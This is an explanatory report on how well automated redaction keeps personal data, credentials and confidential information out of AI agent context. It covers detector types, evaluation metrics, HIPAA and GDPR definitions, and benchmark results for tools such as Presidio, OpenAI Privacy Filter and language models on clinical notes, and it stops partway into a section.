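# How Reliably Automated Redaction Keeps Secrets out of AI Agent Context

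## How sensitive data reaches an AI agent and what redaction does

Automated redaction uses software to find sensitive passages in a text and delete or replace them before the text goes to someone who should not see them. Hospitals have long used it to prepare patient records for research, and companies now also run it on the text they send to AI models. Sensitive passages may contain personal data, which is information that identifies a person directly or in combination with other details. They may also contain credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to a computer system. A third kind, confidential business information, is harder to define but can include plans for an unreleased product or the terms of a deal.

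An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Tools are programs that read files, query databases or run commands. Unlike chat users, who know what they typed, people who give an agent a task often don't know what it will read while doing it.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer at a company that makes appointment software for clinics asks an AI agent to find out why reminder texts stopped going out last night. The request contains nothing sensitive. The agent program on the developer's laptop sends it to a model on a provider's servers. The model cannot open files on the laptop, so it returns an instruction to read a certain file. The program reads the file, adds the contents to the conversation and sends the updated conversation to the model.

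| Model call | New text since the last call | What comes in with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's request | Nothing sensitive |
| 2 | A notes file from the project folder | A plan to launch a billing product in March |
| 3 | Rows from the reminders database | A patient's name, phone number and clinic |
| 4 | Output of a shell command that lists running programs | An API key, the credential one program uses to log in to another |

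The last row follows an example from Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, a system for cleaning agent transcripts. The debugging command `ps` printed the full command line of a running experiment, which contained a key for a cloud AI service that nobody had typed into the conversation.

A model's context is everything it receives in one call, including earlier turns and tool outputs. The program usually resends the earlier turns with every call because the model needs them to continue the task. By call 4, the context therefore holds the product plan, the patient's name and the key. In a twenty-call task, the program sends the plan nineteen times, the patient's name eighteen times and the key seventeen times, though each came in only once. A redactor that catches the key on its way in keeps it out of all seventeen calls. One that misses it may catch it on a later call, but by then the key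 has already left the laptop.

### Who might read it

The model provider is the most obvious party that can read sensitive data in a prompt. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight ways to protect prompts, assumes a provider that is curious but not malicious. Such a provider logs requests, may keep them for debugging or training, and may have to hand them over under a subpoena. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the provider decrypts the text to process it. The paper also considers leaks through a software component bundled with the application, which passes prompt metadata to a monitoring company. Xia and Park cite an accidental leak, in which a ChatGPT glitch let some users see titles from other users' chat histories.

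Stored transcripts can also expose sensitive data to people who open them later, such as a colleague chasing a bug or a contractor with access to the logs. Whether redaction prevents this depends on where it runs. *LLM-Redactor* can run as a relay between the agent and the provider, which redacts what the provider receives but leaves the agent's own record on the laptop unchanged.

The agent can also disclose sensitive data when it writes to people. If it pastes the failing database row into a support ticket to the company that delivers the text messages, that company receives a patient's name. This disclosure is separate from any made to the model provider.

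Redaction cannot hide everything. Agyemang and colleagues do not try to hide the timing or volume of requests, and they note that deleting a company's name from a prompt achieves little if the provider already knows it from billing.

### Detect, replace, send, restore

Most redaction systems for language models start with a detector that runs locally and marks spans, which are continuous stretches of text that it classifies as sensitive. Agyemang and colleagues use fixed patterns to detect items with a rigid format, such as email addresses and some kinds of key. For the rest, they use a named-entity recogniser, a program that labels words as people, places or organisations. In a strict mode, their system refuses to send a request if the detector has low confidence about a span.

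The program then replaces each span with either a placeholder, which is a label such as PERSON_1, or a surrogate, which is a realistic false value. The same original always gets the same replacement, so the model can link two mentions of one person. The cleaned text goes to the provider. When the answer comes back, the program uses a table to replace each placeholder with its original value.

The table that matches placeholders to the original values is itself a list of secrets. Agyemang and colleagues hold it only in memory and discard it after each request. If the program crashes, the placeholders stay in the answer, which they consider better than leaving the table on disk. In an agent session, turn 15 may refer to something from turn 3, so Xia and Park keep one table for the whole session. Their system gives the model a false key with the right format. The model writes a command using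 the false key, and the local program substitutes the real one only when it runs the command.

Redaction treats file paths similarly, changing `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` to `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The new path still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. The model may need this information, but anyone else who reads the transcript can see it too.

Restoring real values in the wrong place also undoes the protection. If the draft ticket reads "the message to PERSON_1 failed" and the program restores the name before sending the ticket, the recipient gets the name. Someone has to decide for each destination whether real values may reappear there.

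### Three ways it fails

The simplest failure is a miss, in which the detector doesn't find an item of a kind it is supposed to find. The key in the `ps` listing could easily be missed this way, because it sat inside a nested shell expression, and a scanner that looks for text like `api_key=` followed by a value would pass over it. Agyemang and colleagues say that the privacy guarantee is exactly the detector's recall, the share of sensitive items it finds. If it finds 95% of email addresses, the other 5% go to the provider.

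A detector can follow its instructions exactly and still let secrets through if its definition of "sensitive" leaves them out. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. They asked language models to remove the identifiers on the standard US list for health records. In a representative run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 items, 61 of which were local terms such as building names and the hospital's abbreviation, "TCH". Naming four categories of local terms in the instructions cut those 61 misses to 13, so the model was already able to recognise most of them. The product plan in the invented task is a worse case because no ready-made list of sensitive types will include it.

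In the remaining kind of failure, the software detects and removes every listed item, but what is left still points to one person. HHS, the US health department, gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "former president of the State University". If the record also gave an age or a state, almost anyone could work out who the patient is. Details that identify nobody alone but can do so in combination are called quasi-identifiers. Linking a cleaned text back to its subject is called re-identification, and a later section returns to it.

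The remedy depends on the type of failure. A better detector fixes a miss. Only someone who knows the organisation can fix the definition, and the last problem may require removing facts that the task needs.

### Counting what a detector finds

To score a detector, researchers compare its output with a gold standard, a set of labels people made by hand. Suppose the gold standard marks 10 sensitive spans in a batch of documents, and the detector flags 12 spans, of which 8 are among the 10 and 4 are harmless.

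- Recall is the share of truly sensitive items that it found: 8/10, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the rest: 2/10, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that were truly sensitive: 8/12, or 67%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73.

F1 is popular because it is a single number, but it gives equal weight to a leaked name and a needlessly deleted word. If the figures in the example were swapped, so that recall was 67% and precision 80%, F1 would still be 0.73, but the detector would leak a third of the items instead of a fifth. For this reason, Palacios and colleagues treat recall as the main safety measure.

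The unit of counting matters at least as much. Suppose the 10 spans lie in 5 documents, two in each. The detector finds 8 spans, which are addresses, dates and full names totaling 38 words. It misses a surname and an API key, one word each, in different documents. For this same output, recall is 95% by word (38 of 40) and 80% by span (8 of 10), but only 60% of the documents (3 of 5) have nothing left unredacted. The word count is close to useless for credentials, because one surviving key is enough to open the system. The count by document comes closest to what a patient would care about.

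Researchers also have to decide how to count partial redactions. If the software masks a first name and leaves the surname, Palacios and colleagues count a miss. They ignore the type of label, so a date masked as a name still counts as found. Agyemang and colleagues report both strict and loose counts. In 200 invented prompts that identify people or organisations by description, 11.4% of the marked passages survived redaction word for word. The figure rises to 95.0% when it also includes passages that left behind any matching fragment of four or more characters. The lower figure understates what leaks, since replacing a company's name inside a long description breaks the exact match but leaves the rest of the description intact. The higher one overstates it, because the four matching characters may only be a common word.

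Overall scores can also be high when detection is poor in less common categories. Dates made up 72.1% of the labelled spans in the Texas notes, so an overall score there mostly measures how well dates were found. With the standard instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 95.8% of all spans but only 54.8% of those in the category "other unique ID".

The human annotations used as the gold standard also miss identifiers. The models in the Texas study redacted 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted every one as an error. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers. These came from the ten notes with the most disagreement, so we can't infer from them how many of the 414 were real. Still, the models' true precision was higher than their score. True recall may well be lower than the score, in this study or any other, because the scoring leaves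 out any item that both the annotators and the detector missed.

### What the law counts as de-identified

De-identification is redaction meant to stop a record from being tied to a person. In the United States, the main definition comes from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA covers protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable information about someone's health, care or payment for care, held by healthcare providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. The rule, in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, allows two ways to de-identify PHI.

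Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 types of identifier that concern the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names; places smaller than a state; and all parts of dates except the year, along with ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
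- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Such limits make people harder to identify. HHS cites estimates that full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out over half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%.

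To meet Safe Harbor, an organisation must remove the listed identifiers and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. A mention that the patient is a university president, for example, could do so. HHS applies the list to free text as well as database fields, and parts of identifiers, such as initials or the last four digits of a social security number, must also be removed. Doctors' names may stay. The rule has no permitted miss rate so, read literally, a note in which the software found 49 of 50 identifiers does not meet Safe Harbor.

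The other route, expert determination, does allow for some error. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and must document why. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small", so the expert must judge it based on the data and the recipient. HHS acknowledges that some risk remains with either route.

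HIPAA also allows an organisation to replace a patient's identity with a code it can reverse, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the organisation does not disclose the mechanism for reversing it. A placeholder such as PERSON_1 meets these conditions, but a scrambled version of the patient's name made with a public formula and no secret key does not, because a recipient could run the formula on a list of names and look for a match.

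The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers all kinds of personal data and distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data. Pseudonymised data cannot be attributed to a specific person without additional information, which the holder keeps separately. It still counts as personal data for anyone who could use that information. Data is anonymous, and outside the regulation, only if the person is no longer identifiable by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A redactor's table of placeholders is additional information in this sense, so a company that keeps the table still holds personal data.

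Redacted text may still be personal data in the hands of the model provider, even though the provider never sees the table. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about a banking authority that had passed coded comments from members of the public to a consulting firm, the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*). The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the EU's data protection authorities, largely prevent anyone who redacts before calling a model from relying on that ruling. Under the draft, a firm that processes data on another's behalf must judge the data from that other party's position. A provider that only answers its customer's requests looks like such a firm, and if it is one, the redacted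 text is personal data in its hands too.

The definition is under negotiation. The European Commission proposed narrowing it in November 2025. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep it as it is and to add standards for pseudonymisation, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

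## How detectors find names, numbers and other identifiers

Software has to decide which characters to remove from a text before any legal standard can apply to it. Developers mostly choose among four kinds of detector: fixed patterns, named-entity recognisers, prompted language models, and classifiers trained on personal data. Each makes different mistakes, and a single line of text can cause several of them.

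In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) gave three detectors a line of invented personal details, written like shorthand in a customer record with no punctuation between items. The word "name" comes before William Stevenson, "address" before 588 Erickson Hills Suite 055 in South Brandytown, PA, "ssn" before the social security number 486-34-9478, and "dob" before the date of birth 08/21/1981.

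### Patterns and checksums

A pattern detector finds every place in the raw text where the characters fit a template. For US Social Security numbers, the template is three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. Only 486-34-9478 fits it in the Stevenson record. The detector doesn't use the surrounding words, so the missing punctuation doesn't affect the match.

Payment card numbers also contain a check digit, which lets software reject many strings that have the right length but aren't card numbers. Under the usual rule, the Luhn checksum, the software starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds the results to the remaining digits. A valid number's total is a multiple of 10. The standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes, whereas 1234 5678 9012 3456 gives 64 and fails. About one random string in ten passes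 by chance. The check also lowers recall somewhat, because it rejects a real card number that has one mistyped digit, even though the other digits are correct.

Pattern detectors miss identifiers that don't fit their patterns, and no pattern can describe people's names. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests, the email pattern missed "eugenewalker at example dot com", which has no @ sign, and the phone pattern missed a number that ended in the extension x84895. Patterns that are too loose flag text they shouldn't, as when the date pattern flagged bare numbers such as 6574.

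### Named-entity recognition and Presidio

A named-entity recogniser learns from text in which people have marked the names, places and dates. It labels each word based on both the word itself and the words around it. The recogniser in spaCy, a popular open-source language library, found William Stevenson in the record but missed South Brandytown. It has no label for social security numbers.

Presidio, an open-source framework originally developed by Microsoft, runs pattern matching and a named-entity recogniser (spaCy's by default) on the same text and combines the results. On the Stevenson record, Presidio found the name, the social security number and the date of birth, but not the town, because spaCy missed it.

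Unfamiliar place names are a common weakness of this design. Zafar and Nowaczyk used program-generated town names, such as "Salaston" and "Kellieborough", in their test texts, and spaCy almost never recognised them. Real towns should be easier, since many appear in the training text. The invented names better represent the name of a small clinic or a new housing estate.

Missing punctuation causes errors at the edges of names. In one text, spaCy labelled all of "Kimberly Snyder DVM dob" as a person. It also labelled places such as "East David" as people. Neither error leaks anything if the program deletes both people and places, although the program also deletes a few harmless words.

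### Prompting a language model

A language model prompted to find identifiers answers in text, which a program must then turn into redactions. One method is to ask the model to list the sensitive strings, then search the original text for each one. If the model copies a string with one character wrong, the search fails and the string stays in the text. Zafar and Nowaczyk asked for such a list from Qwen2.5-3B, which is small enough to run on a company's own machines. On the Stevenson record, the model found most items but returned the street and town as one address.

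They then measured recall on 100 tidy texts and on 560 messy ones with typos, slang, abbreviations, mixed languages or run-together words:

| Item | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.967 | 0.951 | 0.733 | 0.777 |
| Place | 0.725 | 0.457 | 0.938 | 0.471 |
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| Phone number | 0.800 | 0.763 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
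| Social security number | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Card number | 0.900 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.543 |

Some of Qwen's low figures overstate what a redactor would leak, because Zafar and Nowaczyk count an item as found only if its label is right. A town labelled as part of a longer address counts as a missed place, and a card number labelled as a social security number counts as a missed card, although a redactor would have deleted both. However, Zafar and Nowaczyk accept any overlap with the true span, so a half-masked name counts as found.

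The missed names are harder to excuse, as are Qwen's failures to return a valid list for 14 of the 560 messy texts (2.5%). Without a valid list, the program redacts nothing, so if it still sends the text on, every identifier in it leaks.

The other method is to have the model rewrite the whole text with placeholders. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) found that some models changed text that contained nothing sensitive. One model added a name placeholder to the end of "Thank you for your interest". An agent could act on such an addition in a program or settings file as if it were real. On 1,000 invented texts, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.900 and OpenAI's o3 had 0.860, even with worked examples in the prompt. A much smaller BERT model trained to label entities reached 0.982. Newer language models may well do better.

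If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, sending it a text to redact discloses that text to the provider.

### Inside Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released as a free download, is a classifier trained on personal data. It works much like a named-entity recogniser, but its labels are the categories people want to redact. It has 1.5 billion parameters, uses 50 million of them for each token, and can run on a laptop. OpenAI built it from a text-generating model by replacing the final layer, which predicted the next token, with one that labels each token in the input. The filter therefore cannot return a malformed list or add words to the text.

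OpenAI Privacy Filter takes in text as a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight categories that the filter detects: private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets, which include credentials. Each category has four classes, for a token that begins a span, lies inside it, ends it or forms a whole span alone. One more class marks text to leave in place, which makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 classes. The filter gives each token a score for every class.

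In the Stevenson record, a correct output would mark "William" as the beginning of a person's name and "Stevenson" as the end. The social security number would count as an account number, since Privacy Filter has no separate category for it.

The filter does not simply pick the most probable class for each token, because the result might make no sense. Suppose the scores for the name, written as probabilities, were as follows:

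| Token | Begins a person | Ends a person | Whole name | Leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stevenson | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the filter labels each word of "William Stevenson" separately, the highest-scoring labels are "begins a person" for "William" and "leave in place" for "Stevenson". That would expose the surname, and it is also invalid because a span that begins must end. The Viterbi algorithm instead compares whole sequences of labels and allows only valid ones. Labeling "William" as the beginning of a person and "Stevenson" as the end scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Labeling "William" as a whole name and leaving "Stevenson" in place scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The filter uses the higher-scoring sequence, so it masks both words. To avoid scoring every possible sequence, the algorithm moves through the text and keeps only the best sequence so far that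 ends in each label.

Users can shift the balance between recall and precision by changing the weight the algorithm gives to certain steps, such as starting a span or staying outside one. If a token scores 0.7 for "leave in place" and 0.3 for "secret", the filter normally leaves it. If the user triples the weight on starting a span, the "secret" score rises to 0.9 and the filter masks the token. It will also mask more harmless tokens with similar scores.

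A detector's settings can greatly change how much it finds. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) tested Privacy Filter on PIIBench, a collection of 100,002 texts with 82 types of personal information. With default settings, the filter found only 20.5% of the sensitive characters, at a precision of 78.4%. With a threshold set directly on the token scores instead, it found 62.5%, but precision fell to 43.5%. Given how much of the collection is sensitive, this means the filter masked about 15% of the harmless text, up from about 1%. An agent might struggle to do its task with that much missing.

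Default recall is low partly because the eight categories leave out many of the 82 types, such as employers. Users can't add a category through the settings, so they have to train the filter further. Tyagi and colleagues trained a DeBERTa model, another kind of classifier, for PIIBench, and it reached 78.7% recall and 78.2% precision.

Another option is to run several detectors at once. Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend this because an item then leaks only if every detector misses it, but they did not test it. Tyagi and colleagues combined Privacy Filter with a detector that flags text that a language model assigns a low probability. The two flagged almost entirely different text, but combining them raised recall only from 62.5% to 64.4%, so detectors that flag different text may still not catch much of what the others miss.

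The eight categories also leave out most confidential business information, which a later section covers. In OpenAI's example email, the filter masks the date of a product launch as a private date but leaves the words "product launch" in place.

### With and without a clue

De Bourcy and colleagues report that the filter has a token recall of 0.980 and a precision of 0.940 on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of invented texts in six languages. On CredData, which consists of program code containing passwords and keys, its recall is 0.965 and its precision is 0.747. The filter therefore appears to miss 2% of sensitive tokens in ordinary text and 3.5% in code, but because these figures count tokens, a long key with only its last few characters exposed counts as mostly found. When a detection must match the exact span, F1 is 0.926 on PII-Masking-300k and 0.617 on CredData.

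The same researchers also ran a harder test with short English examples. In some, a clue such as "This is my home landline number" came before the value. In others it came after, and in the rest there was only the value. Each version had about 1,200 examples. Recall was as follows:

| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Person | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
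| Web address | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Secret | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| Overall | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

Email addresses have a distinctive format, so the filter hardly needs a clue from the surrounding text to recognize them. Phone numbers without a clue are just runs of digits, and the filter misses about two thirds of them. It misses a similar share of secrets without a clue, and 29% of secrets even when a clue precedes them.

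Tool outputs often separate a value from the words that explain it. A database program can print rows without column names. A command that displays a file containing an access token prints only the token. The query or file name that would help identify the value is in an earlier step, so a redactor that scans each output separately can't use it.

JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, usually puts a label such as "phone" just before the number. If OpenAI's figures applied here, the filter would find 92% of phone numbers in JSON and 32% of those in bare rows. The real difference is probably smaller, since a name in the next column is also a hint. Even so, redaction of the same database could be much more reliable in one output format than in another.

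### Odd formats, other languages and distant definitions

Unusual formatting also lowers recall, though the effect varies widely. In tests by de Bourcy and colleagues, recall was 0.631 for values with extra spaces inside them, 0.674 for numbers spelled out in words and 0.812 for values broken across lines, which can happen when a terminal wraps its output. Precision in the line-break test was only 0.453, partly because the filter labelled pieces of broken web addresses as people. The filter found 97.6% of addresses written with "[dot]" in place of a full stop, which a pattern that matches only the usual punctuation would miss.

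Misleading context can also cause detectors to miss a value. One test text introduced a gift card number as a sequence of dice rolls. Recall was 0.687 across 178 examples like this.

On the six languages of PII-Masking-300k, recall ranged from 0.937 for Dutch to 0.969 for French. On texts OpenAI made in 13 other languages, recall ranged from 0.801 for Hausa to 0.931 for Portuguese. On short examples with the clue first, recall in 11 other languages was between 0.715 and 0.821. It is unclear how much lower this is than in English, because the model card lists English recall as 0.956 in this comparison and 0.863 in the earlier test, apparently for the same 1,181 examples.

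Sometimes the explanation of a value comes long before the value itself. In another of OpenAI's tests, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, chats about other things and then gives the number, labelling it only "marigold". Recall fell as the distance between the explanation and the number grew. De Bourcy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such cases.

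Each of Privacy Filter's eight layers lets a token use information from at most 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel no more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens. The filter therefore cannot use a column heading at the top of a long table to interpret a number several thousand tokens below, even though it accepts inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

### Why an outside evaluation scored it lower

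In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the unmodified filter on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages and often got much lower scores than OpenAI had. The figures below are for English and include Presidio and GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that Uppala asked to list sensitive strings.

| Benchmark | Privacy Filter precision | Privacy Filter recall | Privacy Filter F1 | Presidio F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
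| AI4Privacy, general | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Kiji, customer support | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| Gretel, financial | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.576 |
| SPY, medical | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |

AI4Privacy here is PII-Masking-300k, the dataset on which OpenAI reported a token F1 of 0.960. Uppala counted a span as correct only if it started and ended at the same characters as the label. Masking "Mr William Stevenson" when the label covers only "William Stevenson" therefore counts as one miss and one false alarm, although nothing has leaked.

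OpenAI's own F1 was 0.926 when scored by exact span, so the change from scoring tokens to scoring spans accounts for about a third of the gap between 0.960 and 0.855. The rest may come from differences in the data. OpenAI left out labels that didn't match any of its categories and corrected some contradictory ones, while Uppala used a sample of 2,000 texts. Neither paper separates these effects.

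By contrast, the fall in F1 from 0.855 on AI4Privacy to 0.464 on the medical texts is mainly due to precision, which drops from 0.862 to 0.324. Recall drops only from 0.849 to 0.818. If precision had stayed the same, F1 would have been 0.84.

SPY's labelling policy probably explains most of the drop. SPY consists of invented medical and legal questions, and its labels cover only the personal details of whoever wrote the question. If the filter correctly masks a relative's phone number, that counts as a false alarm. Email addresses look much alike in any dataset, yet the filter's F1 for them was 0.969 on AI4Privacy and 0.504 on SPY's medical questions. De Bourcy and colleagues found that further training on a tenth of SPY's training data raised token F1 from 0.545 to 0.962. Some of that gain may reflect quirks of the invented texts, but it suggests that the filter scored poorly mainly because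 it hadn't been trained on SPY's labelling rules.

The misses are not just a result of labelling policy. De Bourcy and colleagues found a token recall of 0.795 on SPY before further training, so about a fifth of the sensitive text remained readable. They attribute this partly to unusual types of account number. The recall of 0.818 could not show how much text was exposed, because exact matching counts partly masked items as missed. For a company with similar documents, a miss rate of about 20% is a better guide than either the 0.464, which is too pessimistic, or OpenAI's 0.980, which is too optimistic.

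GPT-4o missed far fewer identifiers in the medical texts, with a recall of 0.949. Uppala doesn't report recall for Presidio, so Presidio's low F1 scores could come from missed identifiers, false alarms or both.

Uppala also advises against using Privacy Filter on non-Latin scripts, because its F1 was only 0.038 on Farsi and 0.027 on Ukrainian. This evidence is weak because the scores come from MultiCoNER, which tests name detection in general text, where many of the people are likely to be public figures whom the filter should leave unredacted. Even in English, the filter's recall on MultiCoNER was only 0.281. On OpenAI's invented personal data, its recall was 0.890 for Russian, which uses the Cyrillic script as Ukrainian does, and 0.856 for Arabic.

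### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

Benchmarks contain far more personal data than ordinary traffic, so a detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, looks better on them than it will be in use. Consider a detector that finds 95% of the texts that contain a phone number and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If half of the texts in a benchmark contain one, 95% of its flags are correct. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) found phone numbers in only 0.41% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. On those conversations, the same detector would make about 390 correct flags and 5,000 false ones, so only 7% would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the conversations without a phone number, it would make about 100 false flags, and 80% of its flags would be correct.

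Hsu and Berlin of Cisco therefore set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of those conversations for any one category, then compared recall on two benchmarks of invented texts. This is a fairer test for live use because no detector can gain recall just by flagging more. It also shows how much a detector can find while limiting false flags that would interrupt users or blank out text they need.

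The comparison covered Privacy Filter, Cisco's own detector, and two versions of GLiNER, a detector that accepts category names as part of its input. Privacy Filter's results covered only email addresses and phone numbers. Its recall for email addresses was 0.990 on a later edition of AI4Privacy and 0.986 on Nemotron, the other benchmark. For phone numbers, it had the best recall of the four on AI4Privacy, 0.948, but the worst on Nemotron, 0.866. The Nemotron figure rose to 0.917 when Hsu and Berlin allowed false alarms on 0.5% of conversations.

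Cisco's detector, with about a tenth as many parameters as Privacy Filter, had the highest recall in 11 of the 14 comparisons. Its developers had an advantage because they used a language model to relabel the benchmarks and the chatbot conversations with the same written definitions they used for the detector's training data. It still came first in 9 of the 14 under the benchmarks' original labels. The test counted a category as found if a detector flagged it anywhere in a text, so recall could be lower in redaction, which requires finding every instance.

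Changing the labels without changing the detectors moved some results by up to 69 percentage points. Cisco's detector found 92.3% of social security numbers in AI4Privacy under the new labels and 23.7% under the original ones. The new labels leave out many values that have no nearby clue to what they are. For example, the original labels mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Across five categories, 54.2% of the examples marked in both sets of labels contain a word that names the category, compared with 0.24% of those marked only in the original set.

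That choice makes sense for screening chat messages, where flagging every unexplained number would cause constant false alarms. It suits tool outputs less well, because an unexplained number there may belong to a real patient. Hsu and Berlin also set their thresholds on conversations, whereas logs and terminal output contain many more long strings of digits and letters. A company that wants the same false-alarm rate for its agents would have to recalibrate the thresholds on the agents' own traffic, which might lower recall.

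## How much clinical de-identification misses

Researchers have been testing redaction on clinical notes for about thirty years. Hospitals hold millions of notes that would be useful for research, and US law lets them share de-identified notes without asking each patient. Removing the identifiers by hand takes about 87 seconds per note, according to an earlier measurement cited in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri et al., 2026). At that rate, a million notes would take one person about twelve working years.

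Work on clinical de-identification has produced thousands of pages in which people have marked every identifier they could find. Few other kinds of document have comparable examples. Developers of clinical tools have had these pages to learn from and HIPAA's fixed list of identifiers as a target. If their tools still miss many identifiers, there is little reason to expect better results on the mixed files and tool outputs that an agent reads.

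### Shared tests and early tools

*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) describes deid, an early tool that looks words up in lists of names and places and applies patterns and simple rules. Philter, released in 2020, also relies on rules and dictionaries. Later tools mostly learn from labelled notes.

Many of those labelled notes come from i2b2, a US research project that organised shared tasks, in which competing teams ran their systems on the same notes. The 2006 task used 889 discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The 2014 task used 1,304 records and a longer list of identifier types, and a related task in 2016 used 1,000 psychiatric notes. All three sets came from one health system, Partners HealthCare in Boston, and contain surrogates in place of the real identifiers. The 2016 set is no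 longer distributed because of privacy concerns.

The best system in the 2014 task reached an F1 of 0.977, but off-the-shelf tools do much worse. In *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, Heider and Meystre (2024) ran six of them, without retraining, on the three shared sets and on notes from their university hospital. Average recall for names was 48.8% for deid, 66.9% for MIST, 84.1% for NeuroNER and 88.1% for NLM Scrubber. CliniDeID scored highest, at 95.9%, but Heider and Meystre helped develop it.

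A tool's published score may not be reproducible even on the notes its developers used. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, reran six tools and consistently got lower scores than the original papers reported. Some of the difference comes from what counts as an identifier. For example, before scoring their tool, Philter's developers dropped the 2014 labels for any information that HIPAA does not require hospitals to remove.

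### Twelve systems on the Texas notes

The notes in the Texas Children's Hospital study still had their real identifiers, which is rare in research because nobody can legally publish such notes. Palacios and colleagues ran eight language models and four other systems on the same 100 notes, in which annotators had marked 5,322 spans. The table shows the four other systems and four of the models, all using the standard instructions, which list HIPAA's identifiers.

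| System | Recall | Precision | Spans missed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 57.4% | 96.4% | 2,270 |
| TiDE | 75.9% | 80% | 1,280 |
| spaCy plus patterns | 77.3% | 34.4% | 1,210 |
| OpenMed | 80.1% | 69.4% | 1,060 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 88% | 370 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% | 210 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% | 160 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% | 90 |

OpenMed is a 434-million-parameter classifier trained to find personal data. TiDE, which Stanford's hospitals use, combines a named-entity recogniser, pattern matching and a search for each patient's known names and numbers. Palacios and colleagues turned that search off so that every system worked only from the note. TiDE's 75.9% may therefore understate how well it performs in normal use.

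Palacios and colleagues rank Sonnet first because it has the best F1. A hospital that cares mainly about leaks might prefer DeepSeek, which missed fewer than half as many spans as Sonnet but made 2,264 false flags, compared with Sonnet's 679. Large models can still give unusable results. The 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss had a precision of only 19.8%, and the 20-billion-parameter version often cut its output short, which put its recall below TiDE's.

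TiDE found every medical record number, which have a regular format, but only 65.0% of places, 47.9% of phone numbers and 15.7% of the category "other unique ID". Many of the phone numbers were pager codes and internal extensions, which are too short for the usual patterns. The better language models can recognise such numbers from context, as in "page Dr Lee at 4471". The four with the best F1 found about 97% of phone numbers on average, but about 64% of other unique IDs. Places and other unique IDs together made up only 3.7% of the labelled spans, so they hardly affect the overall scores.

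The misses were also spread widely enough that no model fully cleaned more than 65% of the notes.

### Identifiers that only the hospital knows

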